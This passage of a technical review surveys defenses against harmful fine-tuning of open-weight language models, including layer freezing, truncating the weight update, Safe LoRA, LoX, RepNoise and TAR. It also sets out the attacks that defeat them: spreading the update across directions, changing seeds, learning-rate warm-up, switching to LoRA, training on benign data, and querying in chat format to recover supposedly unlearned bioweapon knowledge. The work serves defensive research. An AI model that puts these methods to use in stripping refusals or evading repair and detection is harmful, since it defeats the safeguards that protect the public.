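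Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer's computation is the dominant cause of the lost refusals, but the patching result alone can't establish that. The state leaving the final layer almost completely determines the first word, so copying in a clean one would restore nearly the whole margin wherever the damage lay. This is why Lee and colleagues use a final-layer patch as their ceiling. The gradual rise is more informative, because Lee and colleagues saw a sudden step at layer 15 on a version of the same model. The two experiments differ in training data, training method (full fine-tuning against LoRA), and what they patch and score, so it isn't clear which difference matters. But a provider choosing layers to freeze could reach different answers depending on which experiment it used.

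Research on factual knowledge had already distinguished locating a behavior from changing it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they added noise to the words naming its subject and then restored clean activations at a few layers. For a prompt about the location of the Space Needle, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Layers appeared to carry the fact if restoring their activations raised that probability again.

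They then used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. Edits worked better at some layers than others, but this had little to do with which layers appeared to carry the fact. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and adding the fact's location raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at every tested layer except the last achieved, on average, more than 96% of the possible change.

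Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. When they erased or strengthened facts, location still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked. They studied facts rather than refusals, and used short prompts and models that are small by current standards. Still, the comparison shows why protecting refusal by freezing layers is harder than changing a fact. An editor can pick almost any layer, while a provider has to block every layer through which training could remove refusal.

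### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Freezing the lower layers did not increase refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, but it did reduce the share of answers that Llama-Guard rated unsafe. On OLMo-2-13B that share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%, and the control freeze had no such effect. On Llama-3.1-8B it fell only slightly.

Lee and colleagues examined what the models wrote instead of stock refusals. Across 1,800 answers from the six models with lower layers frozen, 30% contained no stock refusal but were rated safe by Llama-Guard, up from 7% with nothing frozen. Only one of these 535 answers was degenerate text. The rest were fluent, and the median length was 55 words. Two thirds included an explicit legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the frozen Llama repeated the request and added that it was highly illegal and unethical.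 This answer doesn't help an attacker, but it contains none of the stock refusal phrases.

The same answers would support opposite conclusions depending on how they are scored. If every safe answer counted as a refusal, the frozen OLMo-2-13B would still have refused 37% to 77% of harmful prompts, although it explicitly refused at most 1%. Counting only refusal phrases would miss a real reduction in harmful content. The unsafe rate is closer to what matters for judging misuse, but even by that measure the freeze falls well short of the strict standard that Rosati and colleagues propose, because OLMo-2-13B gave no unsafe answers before the attack.

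Llama-Guard also can't show whether a model has lost the ability to give a harmful answer, because it only classifies the answers the model gives as safe or unsafe. These attacks all stopped at three epochs, and a model that comments on a request at that point might comply after longer training.

### Where freezing worked

Freezing layers preserved refusal when there were few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues tested each model with enough harmful examples that the attack already worked when no layers were frozen.

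| Model | Harmful examples | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, lower layers frozen | Refusal, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

On Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the frozen model refused almost as often as before the attack, and the control protected much less, so the position of the frozen layers mattered on these models. On Yi, the control worked nearly as well, which suggests that freezing any 40 of its 48 layers weakens such a small attack. OLMo-2-13B is missing because no unrestricted attack with five or ten examples succeeded on it. The protection fails quickly as harmful examples are added. The frozen Llama still refused after ten, but its refusal rate had collapsed by 25.

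A provider is more likely to encounter a few harmful examples in an ordinary dataset, so Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 examples of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful. When 5% were harmful, freezing layers 0 to 17 kept refusal at 74–92%, compared with at most 10% when nothing was frozen. The model also learned the ordinary task almost as well as it did without freezing. Refusal fell to 8–14% with 15% harmful data, and to at most 4% with 35%.

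Those percentages may not carry over to larger datasets. Five percent of 100 examples is five, and the frozen Llama also withstood five harmful examples with no ordinary data. In a dataset of 5,000, the same share would be 250 harmful examples, more than any of these attacks used. Li and colleagues' frozen models kept most refusals with 50 harmful examples mixed into 1,000 ordinary ones, so dilution seems to help as well as a low count. However, their models, frozen layers and training method were different, and no experiment here varies the count and the share independently.

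Freezing almost the whole model was the clearest success against fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. With only the top layer trainable, OLMo-2-7B still refused 66% to 73% of harmful prompts and OLMo-2-13B refused 90% to 96%. Llama-Guard classified none of the 13B model's answers as unsafe. With two trainable layers, refusal rates were 33% to 50% for the 7B model and 71% to 78% for the 13B model. The other four models refused at most 13% of harmful prompts in either condition, although at most 3% of Qwen's answers were unsafe, another case of a model losing refusals without producing much harmful content.

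Lee and colleagues do not explain why the OLMo models resist the attack, so a provider would need to run it on a new model to find out whether that model resists it too. A customer who can train only one layer may not be able to teach the model much. This has not been measured, because the test of task learning used Llama with 14 trainable layers.

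## Undoing the harmful weight update

A provider that lets a customer's data change every layer can still step in after training. It has the weights from before and after, so it can work out the change

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{after}}-W_{\text{before}}$$

and remove whatever part of it seems to have damaged refusal. Removing all of it would restore the original model, but the customer would lose everything the model had learned. A repair is therefore worth having only if it separates the harmful learning from the rest. Like freezing, it works only on a provider's own servers.

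### Splitting a weight change into directions

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simpler pieces:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one pattern $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds one pattern $u_i$ to its output. The singular value $s_i$ gives the strength of the piece, and the strongest comes first. Researchers call these pieces singular directions. A small example has two of them:

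$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece has a singular value of 4 and the second has 2. Squaring these values gives each piece's energy, 16 and 4, so the first piece holds 80% of the total. Truncation removes the strongest pieces from every matrix that training changed. In the example, removing the strongest piece leaves only the second. A rank-16 LoRA change has at most 16 pieces per matrix, so removing the top two leaves up to 14.

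### Removing the strongest directions

Alongside their layer-freezing experiments, Lee and colleagues tested truncation on four models. They again attacked the models by training LoRA on the attention matrices for three epochs, with 5 to 100 harmful examples. The table gives the range of refusal rates after repair across all successful attacks.

| Model | Top direction removed | Top two removed | Top four removed | Two random directions removed |
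|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4–98% | 76–100% | 94–98% | 0–14% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 94–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–26% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88–100% | 100% | 100% | 0–26% |

Removing two directions from the harmful weight update restored most or all refusals on every model. The comparison with random directions is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing random directions usually takes away less of the update.

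A model can look repaired only because it now refuses nearly everything. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal direction back into Qwen's activations, the model refused 98% of harmful prompts but also 66% of plainly harmless ones. Truncation did not have this problem. In a check on three of the models, the repaired versions refused 0.8% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 3.5% for the originals.

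The repair worked much less well when the training changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top two directions after the attention-only attack restored 99% of the original refusal rate. That figure fell to 74% when Lee and colleagues trained all seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer instead of only the four attention matrices, and to 35% when they also trained for eight epochs instead of three. Neither change was designed to defeat the repair, and a customer with ordinary purposes might make both.

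| Llama-3.1-8B, all seven matrices trained | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of the change | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Share of energy in the top two directions | 50% | 55% | 59% | 60% | 61% |
| Refusal after removing them | 85% | 79% | 71% | 41% | 34% |

Removing the top two directions should have become more effective as their share of the energy grew, but the whole change was growing too. A rough calculation from these averages puts the part left behind at about 0.14 after one epoch and 0.44 after eight. By then, the weaker directions may have been large enough to suppress refusal without the two strongest.

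### Spreading the change

An attacker who knows about truncation can train the model so that the weight change is spread more evenly across directions. On Llama-3.1-8B, this left only 15% of the change's energy in the top two directions, compared with about 60% in an ordinary attack, and removing those two restored no refusals. Llama-Guard rated 94% to 98% of the answers unsafe after the repair, almost the same as before. Truncation left a smaller part of the change in place here than it did after three epochs of the ordinary attack, where it still restored most refusals. The size of the remaining part therefore does not by itself determine whether the repair works.

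Another attack designed around truncation was less successful. One of its three runs never removed refusal, and truncation brought refusal back to 72% and 94% in the other two.

A provider might accept a repair that sometimes fails if it could tell when. Lee and colleagues tried to predict failures from how evenly the energy is spread, using the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4}$$

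The ratio equals 16 when 16 directions are equally strong and 1 when a single direction holds all the energy. For the small matrix above, it is about 1.5. They calculated the ratio for 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B and set a threshold that flagged 3 of them. They applied the same threshold to 26 successful attacks. Truncation had failed on 14 of these attacks, meaning it restored less than 80% of the original refusal rate, and the threshold flagged 3 of those 14.

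All three were attacks that spread the change. These attacks were easy to detect, and their scores stayed outside the harmless range even when the spreading was weakened. The detector missed ten ordinary attacks and one run of the less successful adaptive attack, because their energy was distributed much as in harmless training. The detector therefore catches this way of defeating truncation but gives no warning when ordinary training defeats it.

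### Repairing a model trained on mixed data

Truncation matters most when fine-tuning has also taught the model something worth keeping. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B nine times on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful. Removing the top four directions of the weight update brought refusal to 98% or more in all nine runs without making the model refuse more harmless questions. Freezing the lower layers had largely failed when 15% or 35% of the examples were harmful. When 100 harmful examples were mixed with 50 to 800 harmless ones, removing four directions restored refusal to between 91% and 99%.

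It is less clear how much of the benefit of fine-tuning the customer keeps. Lee and colleagues measured this after removing the fewest directions needed to repair each model, which ranged from one to four. The repaired models kept 98% of the gain when measured by how probable they found the reference answers, but only 28% when measured by how closely their own answers matched them. Neither the participation ratio nor the energy share predicted how many directions were enough, and a provider that always removed four would sometimes remove more than necessary.

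For all of these mixed-data models, training updated only the attention matrices and lasted three epochs, the conditions in which truncation had already worked best. The results are encouraging for accidental contamination in short training runs, but a provider can't use them to predict what will happen when a customer trains all the matrices for longer.

### Projecting the change onto alignment directions

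Truncation looks only at the change itself. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, also use the change that alignment made, which they calculate by subtracting a base model from its chat version:

$$V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{base}}$$

They assume that fine-tuning damages safety when it moves the weights in directions that alignment did not use. Safe LoRA therefore compares each layer's update with a filtered version of it:

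$$\Delta W'=C\,\Delta W,\qquad C=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the overall size of $V$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the directions of the original and filtered updates differ by more than a set threshold, the program replaces the original update with the filtered one.

$C$ is not strictly a projection, because it also rescales the update. If $V$ were the small matrix used earlier, $C$ would multiply the part of an update along $V$'s first direction by 3.6 and the part along its second by 0.9, whereas an exact projection would treat them equally. Hsu and colleagues also tried an exact formula, but it leaves every update unchanged when $V$ is square and has full rank. Their main results use the approximate version.

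The next table gives their ASRs, which count every answer without a stock refusal word or phrase as a success. The mixed dataset contained 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples.

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 100 harmful examples | 7.3% | 94.9% | 6.4% |
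| Llama-2-7B-Chat, mixed | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mixed | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% |
| Gemma, mixed | 2.1% | 93.3% | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% |

Both Llama models returned to their original attack success rates after purely harmful training when Hsu and colleagues used Safe LoRA to filter every layer's update. The repaired Llama-2 was also almost exactly as useful as before, scoring 6.34 on a ten-point conversation test, compared with the original's 6.31. One would expect these results if the filter had removed nearly everything the model had learned from that training.

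The mixed data is better evidence that the repair is selective. On Llama-2, filtering about 11% of the adapted layers cut the ASR from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell by less than one percentage point. Gemma lost about 3.5 points and still answered nearly a third of harmful requests. When Hsu and colleagues raised the harmful share of the data to 30% and then 50%, the ASR stayed near 10%. But they filtered 18 and 34 layers in these tests instead of 7, and a provider would have to choose the number of layers without knowing how much of the data was harmful.

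None of these attacks was adapted to the filter. Hsu and colleagues warn that their method is public and that future attackers may be able to get around it.

### Filtering or shrinking

Filtering also shrinks the update, which by itself brings the model closer to the original. To separate the effect of size from that of direction, Lee and colleagues used a close variant of Safe LoRA to filter every changed matrix in attacked copies of Llama-3.1-8B. As a control, they shrank each matrix's update by the same amount without changing its direction. Both methods left the update at only 8% to 17% of its original size.

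| Refusal after repair | Filtered | Only shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, all seven matrices, five epochs | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Ordinary attack, attention only, three epochs | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Attack that spreads the change | 94–98% | 94–98% |

Filtering restored more refusals than shrinking did against ordinary attacks, so the filter's choice of directions helped. Shrinking worked as well as filtering against the attack that defeats truncation. That attack was designed to evade truncation, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would withstand an attack designed to evade it. With a milder threshold of 0.5, some updates went unfiltered, and refusal after the two ordinary attacks stayed at 4% or below. The models in this comparison had learned only harmful answers, so it doesn't measure how much of a customer's task would survive the heavier filtering.

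### Do safety and general learning use the same directions?

Safe LoRA assumes that alignment directions are specifically related to safety. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. The researchers built candidate safety subspaces from the strongest directions of the weight change made by alignment or by extra training on safe answers.

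They fine-tuned each model once on 20,000 math problems and once on 4,000 harmful examples. Then they measured how much of each update's energy lay inside the candidate subspace:

$$E=\frac{\lVert P\,\Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F^2}$$

where $P$ projects a matrix onto the subspace. The share was about the same for useful and harmful updates. It was also about the same as for random subspaces of equal size, so neither kind of learning was concentrated in the alignment directions.

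Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the parts of the updates inside the subspace and tested how the resulting models behaved. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B, with harmfulness scored from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.74 for harmfulness and 20% for math accuracy. With the full updates, it scored 3.41 and 30%.

| Share of directions kept | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
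| Harmfulness, alignment directions | 1.81 | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.90 | 3.15 |
| Harmfulness, random directions | 1.77 | 1.91 | 2.15 | 2.57 | 3.03 |
| Math accuracy, alignment directions | 21% | 24% | 26% | 28% | 29% |
| Math accuracy, random directions | 20% | 23% | 25% | 28% | 28% |

Contrary to Safe LoRA's assumption, keeping the alignment directions of the update preserved more of the harm than keeping the same number of random directions, and slightly more of the improvement in math. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update in these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is being trained to do. Safe LoRA's good results may come more from how much of the update it removes than from which directions it keeps. Keeping only 1% of the alignment directions made Llama-2 nearly safe here too, but it also removed nearly all of the improvement in math.

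They also tried the reverse with data that was 20% harmful, removing the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Removing random directions instead left the model at least as safe and lowered accuracy less.

Some other subspace might still be specific to safety, so they compared the updates with each other directly. For two updates, they took the strongest directions of each, with orthonormal bases $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ (sets of perpendicular vectors of length 1), and calculated

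$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top}Q_2\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of directions. The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when one contains the other. Two single directions at an angle of 60 degrees have an overlap of 0.25.

If models had a dedicated safety subspace, the updates from alignment and harmful fine-tuning should overlap more than any other pair, because both change safety, though in opposite directions. In every model and layer, some other pair overlapped more, usually the useful and harmful updates. Their overlap may be inflated because both updates started from the same aligned model and used the same training settings. But in models given extra safety training, the safety and useful updates overlapped most, which a shared starting point doesn't explain.

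Harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped in the models' activations, but Lee and colleagues' probes could distinguish such prompts. Both findings can be true because two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still have different averages.

This kind of overlap would be a problem for any defense that protects a subspace. The defense divides each update into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

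$$\Delta W=P\,\Delta W+(I-P)\,\Delta W$$

If harmful and useful learning are split between the subspace and the rest of the weight update in about the same proportions, blocking either part removes similar shares of both. The provider can then control how much a customer's data changes the model, but it can't selectively block the harmful learning. Blocking a larger subspace would add safety only by removing more of the useful learning too.

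The study examined only linear subspaces. Most of its filtering tests used directions taken from alignment or safety training, whereas truncation takes them from the attacked update. In Lee and colleagues' short mixed-data runs, truncation removed the harmful effect and kept at least some of the learning, so general overlap doesn't rule out a useful repair in some cases.

### Strengthening alignment before release

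Developers of open-weight models can alter the alignment change itself before release. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, do this by amplifying its strongest directions:

$$W_{\text{LoX}}=W_{\text{base}}+\Delta W_{\text{align}}+\alpha\,P_k\,\Delta W_{\text{align}}$$

Here $P_k$ keeps the top $k$ directions and $\alpha$ sets how much to amplify them. If the small matrix were the alignment change, then with $k=1$ and $\alpha=1.25$ the first singular value would rise from 4 to 9 and the second would stay at 2. The method needs no training.

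To choose $k$, Perin and colleagues looked for the smallest number of directions that gave the base model nearly the same ASR as the aligned one. Six directions per matrix were enough for a Llama-2-7B that they had aligned on 65,600 examples. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples from Qi and colleagues' 2023 study, that model had an ASR of 9% with LoX and 63% without it. After fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly dataset, its ASR was 7% with LoX and 52% without it.

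Results on other models and datasets were less even. The table gives the ASR without and with LoX.

| Model and number of alignment examples | GSM8K | Alpaca | Identity shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 65,600 | 11% → 0% | 32% → 9% | 84.3% → 42.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, 22,500 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69.3% → 81.3% |
| Mistral-7B, 65,600 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 36.6% → 3.3% |
| Mistral-7B, 22,500 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48.3% → 16.0% |

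LoX hardly helped Mistral after fine-tuning on Alpaca, and it made the less thoroughly aligned Llama more vulnerable to identity shifting. Perin and colleagues suggest that the method works better when the original alignment is stronger. One Mistral model produced nonsense when amplified with the usual $\alpha$ of 1.25, so they reduced $\alpha$ to 0.5. LoX did preserve the models' ability to learn new tasks, with GSM8K accuracy at most about one percentage point lower.

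The LoX paper explains the benefit by mapping the attack success rate (ASR) at many points around the aligned Llama's weights. The original model sat in a narrow safe region, and fine-tuning on Alpaca moved it out. LoX moved the model to a wider safe region, where the same amount of movement left it safe. This suggests that an attacker would need to move the weights further, which would be weak resistance in Rosati and colleagues' terms.

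Perin and colleagues tested longer training and higher learning rates only on harmless data. Among the versions that had learned Dolly best, the attack success rate was 33% with LoX and 60% without it. On GSM8K at the highest learning rate, LoX gave no benefit and was worse at one checkpoint. They tested the 100 harmful examples with a single training setup, so the 9% doesn't show how much more training would remove refusal.

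LoX also protects only the aligned model and does nothing to prevent misuse of the base model. Perin and colleagues point out that anyone who could use their formula in reverse to weaken alignment must already have the base model, which has no safety training to remove. Developers of many open-weight families, including the Llama models tested here, publish the base model alongside the chat version.

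## Longer training, other learning rates and other random seeds

Many developers of defenses, including LoX's, test harmful fine-tuning with only one training setup. Someone who downloads a model can change that setup, including minor details such as the order of the training examples. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) made small changes of this kind to the published tests of two defenses, RepNoise and TAR. Several of the changes removed most of the claimed protection.

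### How RepNoise and TAR work

*Representation Noising* (2024) introduced RepNoise, which tries to erase what a model has learned about harmful answers. Its loss has three parts:

$$L_{\text{RepNoise}}=L(D_{\text{ordinary}})-\alpha\,L(D_{\text{harmful}})+\beta\,\text{KL}\left(p(z_\theta(x)\mid x)\,\Vert\,N(0,I)\right)$$

The first part keeps the model good at ordinary text, and the second makes harmful answers less probable. The third pushes $z_\theta(x)$, the model's activations on a harmful text $x$, toward random noise, $N(0,I)$. The activations should then contain little that later fine-tuning can use. The developers reported that a defended Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

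TAR, short for Tamper Attack Resistance, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Its main purpose is to suppress hazardous knowledge, and its developers reported only a marginal benefit for refusal. The first stage resembles RepNoise and pushes the activations for hazardous texts toward random vectors. The second stage simulates fine-tuning attacks and trains the model so that the attacked copy still performs badly:

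$$L_{\text{TAR}}=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right]+\beta\,L(D_{\text{ordinary}})$$

For the model Qi and colleagues tested, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is lowest when the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, which makes it useless on hazardous topics. Differentiating through all the updates in a simulated attack is difficult, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, calculates the gradient at $\theta'$ and applies it to $\theta$.

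Qi and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with TAR to lose knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They measured this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 71% and the TAR model close to 25%. The TAR results therefore measure recovered knowledge, unlike the RepNoise results, which measure harmful answers.

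### Running the same attack again

The program that tested RepNoise presented the harmful examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At the two higher of the three published learning rates, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The published results were accurate for the one ordering they used and fell within the range of the new runs.

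TAR's developers meant to shuffle their data, but a function in their training software could restore the original order or override the chosen seed. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data beforehand and repeated three of the published attacks. The TAR paper had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new tests, each attack raised accuracy above 60% in at least one of five runs.

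An attacker can simply keep the run that worked. If a share $p$ of the possible orderings leads to a successful attack, the probability of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If one ordering in five works, an attacker has a 67% chance of succeeding within five tries and an 89% chance within ten. Averaging over seeds hides this, so Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the defender's worst result.

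*Representation Noising* already reported in an appendix that RepNoise's durability varies with the random seed. At a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, the defense lasted three epochs with one seed but failed after one epoch with another. The paper describes the method as very sensitive to its settings and gives this as the reason for not averaging over seeds.

The seed can also change which of two defenses looks better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with a newer defense, BECON, and RepNoise did better under two of the attack settings. The paper then repeated those two comparisons with two more seeds.

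| Harmful score after the attack (lower is better) | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 20 epochs | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON, 20 epochs | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| RepNoise, learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| BECON, learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$ | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

RepNoise won only with the first seed. On average, BECON was better after 20 epochs and about equal at the other setting.

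Undefended models also vary with the seed, but apparently much less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset. The widest spread was for a Llama model with about a billion parameters, whose harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. RepNoise's scores differed by 29 points in one setting and 37 in the other, although on a different benchmark. BECON's differed by at most three points, so a defense doesn't have to be as unpredictable as RepNoise.

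### Changing the training program, the prompt or the data

Qi and colleagues also replaced RepNoise's own fine-tuning program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The original program calculated the loss on every token, including the question and the blank tokens that make examples equal in length, so part of each update went into learning text that was no use to an attacker. The replacement calculated the loss only on the answer, and with it the defended model became as harmful as undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. The test was not especially hard for the defense with either program, because about three quarters of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defense.

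TAR's resistance depended on how the learning rate changed during the attack. One published attack raised the rate over the first 30 updates and then held it constant, and its success varied a lot from run to run. Raising the rate over 100 updates and then gradually lowering it let the attack consistently recover most of the model's accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

The reason seems to be that TAR makes the start of fine-tuning unstable. In attacks with little or no warm-up, the first gradients were extremely large and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model so badly that it couldn't recover the knowledge. A more gradual warm-up avoids this damage. TAR resembles the image-classifier defenses that obscured the gradient, because it disrupts the usual way of training a harmful model but doesn't block other ways. Warm-up instead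 helped safety in the tests of the constrained loss, where small early updates protected the model's refusals.

Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning also largely defeated TAR, as its developers had already reported. Their main result was an average over 28 attack configurations, only two of which used LoRA. As a made-up example, if 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%. That looks like a successful defense, even though an attacker needs only one configuration that works.

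The first TAR model that the developers released still had knowledge that the standard test didn't detect, and Qi and colleagues revealed it without retraining the model. The model scored near 25% when they used the standard test format and took the highest-scoring letter as its answer. When they put the same questions into its usual chat format and let it answer freely, it scored above 45%.

TAR's developers released a second version after this test. They explained that biology texts had got into the ordinary data, so the training had preserved some of the knowledge it was supposed to remove. The second version stayed near 25% in both formats, but it was a much worse model than the original.

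| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |

Its answers to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" were often nonsense. It also complied with more harmful requests than the original model, possibly because the new training had weakened the earlier safety training. This fails the stability condition that Rosati and colleagues proposed, even before anyone attacks the model.

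The last test changed the attacker's data. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, or on 100 identity-shifting examples, restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on the data it was supposed to retain restored much of its accuracy on WMDP-Bio. None of these datasets contained the information the defenses were supposed to have removed. Qi and colleagues conclude that the defenses had hidden the information and that calling this "unlearning" is misleading.

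They confirmed with both teams that they had implemented the defenses correctly. They quote TAR's developers as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 updates, whereas the published abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims "hundreds of steps". The new tests measured accuracy after 1,000 updates. Their results contradict the 5,000-update claim but don't settle whether TAR can withstand a few hundred updates under every schedule.

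### Four assumptions about the attacker

Safe manufacturers already make limited claims like this. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Defenses against harmful fine-tuning also have limits, but these often appear only in the loss used to train the defense.

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defenses and found four basic forms of loss, which they call templates. All four begin with ordinary alignment,

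$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta)=L_s(\theta)+L_c(\theta)$$

where $L_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and $L_c$ is low when it does well on ordinary ones. A third quantity, $L_h$, is low when the model gives harmful answers, so it is the loss that an attacker tries to reduce.

#### A stable region around the released weights

Some defenses train the model to remain safe under the worst small change to it:

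$$L_1(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the changes that the defense trains the model to withstand. These may be changes to the weights or, as in a defense called Vaccine, to the activations. LoX is meant to produce a similar stable region without this training.

The assumed attacker stays inside $\Delta$. Suppose that $\Delta$ includes every weight change up to a size $\rho$, and that each update moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times a gradient of size $g$, always in the same direction. The attack leaves the region after

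$$T>\frac{\rho}{\eta g}$$

updates. If $\rho$ and $g$ are both 1, this takes about 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 33 at 0.03. Real updates differ in size and direction, so real attacks don't follow the formula exactly. It does show how an attacker could get out of a region of any fixed size by training for longer or at a higher learning rate.

#### Removal of harmful representations

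RepNoise belongs to the second group, whose general form is

$$L_2(\theta)=L_{\text{align}}(\theta)-\beta L_h(\theta)+\alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta;D_h)$$

$R_{\text{purge}}$ is a penalty that removes useful structure from the activations on the harmful dataset $D_h$. The defense acts on the representations that exist during its training. It assumes that an attacker depends on these representations and can't build new ones or find others that the penalty missed.

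#### A simulated attack

A third group, which includes TAR, rehearses the attack during training:

$$L_3(\theta)=L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta;D_h)$$

The penalty $R$ depends on what the developer wants the attacked model $\theta'$ to be like. A defense called Booster wants a harmful update to achieve as little as possible. It simulates one update of fixed size $\eta$ along the harmful gradient and penalizes the drop in the harmful loss, which for a small update is approximately

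$$L_h(\theta)-L_h(\theta')\approx\eta\,\lVert\nabla L_h(\theta)\rVert$$

Booster therefore makes the harmful gradient small at the released weights. CTRAP also simulates one harmful update, but trains the resulting model to give a fixed error token in ordinary conversation. Harmful fine-tuning is then meant to leave the attacker with a useless model.

These defenses rely on the real attack being similar to the simulated one and no longer. Booster and CTRAP simulate a single update, and TAR simulates a limited number. A small gradient at the starting point is weak evidence of how large the gradient will be a thousand updates later.

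#### A coupling that damages capability

The fourth group tries to make harmful learning and general ability conflict:

$$L_4(\theta)=L_{\text{align}}(\theta)+L_{\text{couple}}(\theta;D_h,D_c)$$

Here $D_c$ is a set of ordinary tasks. SEAM does this by training the harmful gradient $g_h$ and the ordinary gradient $g_c$ to point in opposite directions. After one small update on harmful data, the loss on ordinary tasks is approximately

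$$L_c(\theta-\eta g_h)\approx L_c(\theta)-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_c$$

When the gradients point in opposite directions, their product $g_h\cdot g_c$ is negative, so the ordinary loss rises as the attacker reduces the harmful loss. Another defense, SDD, trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions. Its developers intend later harmful training to damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

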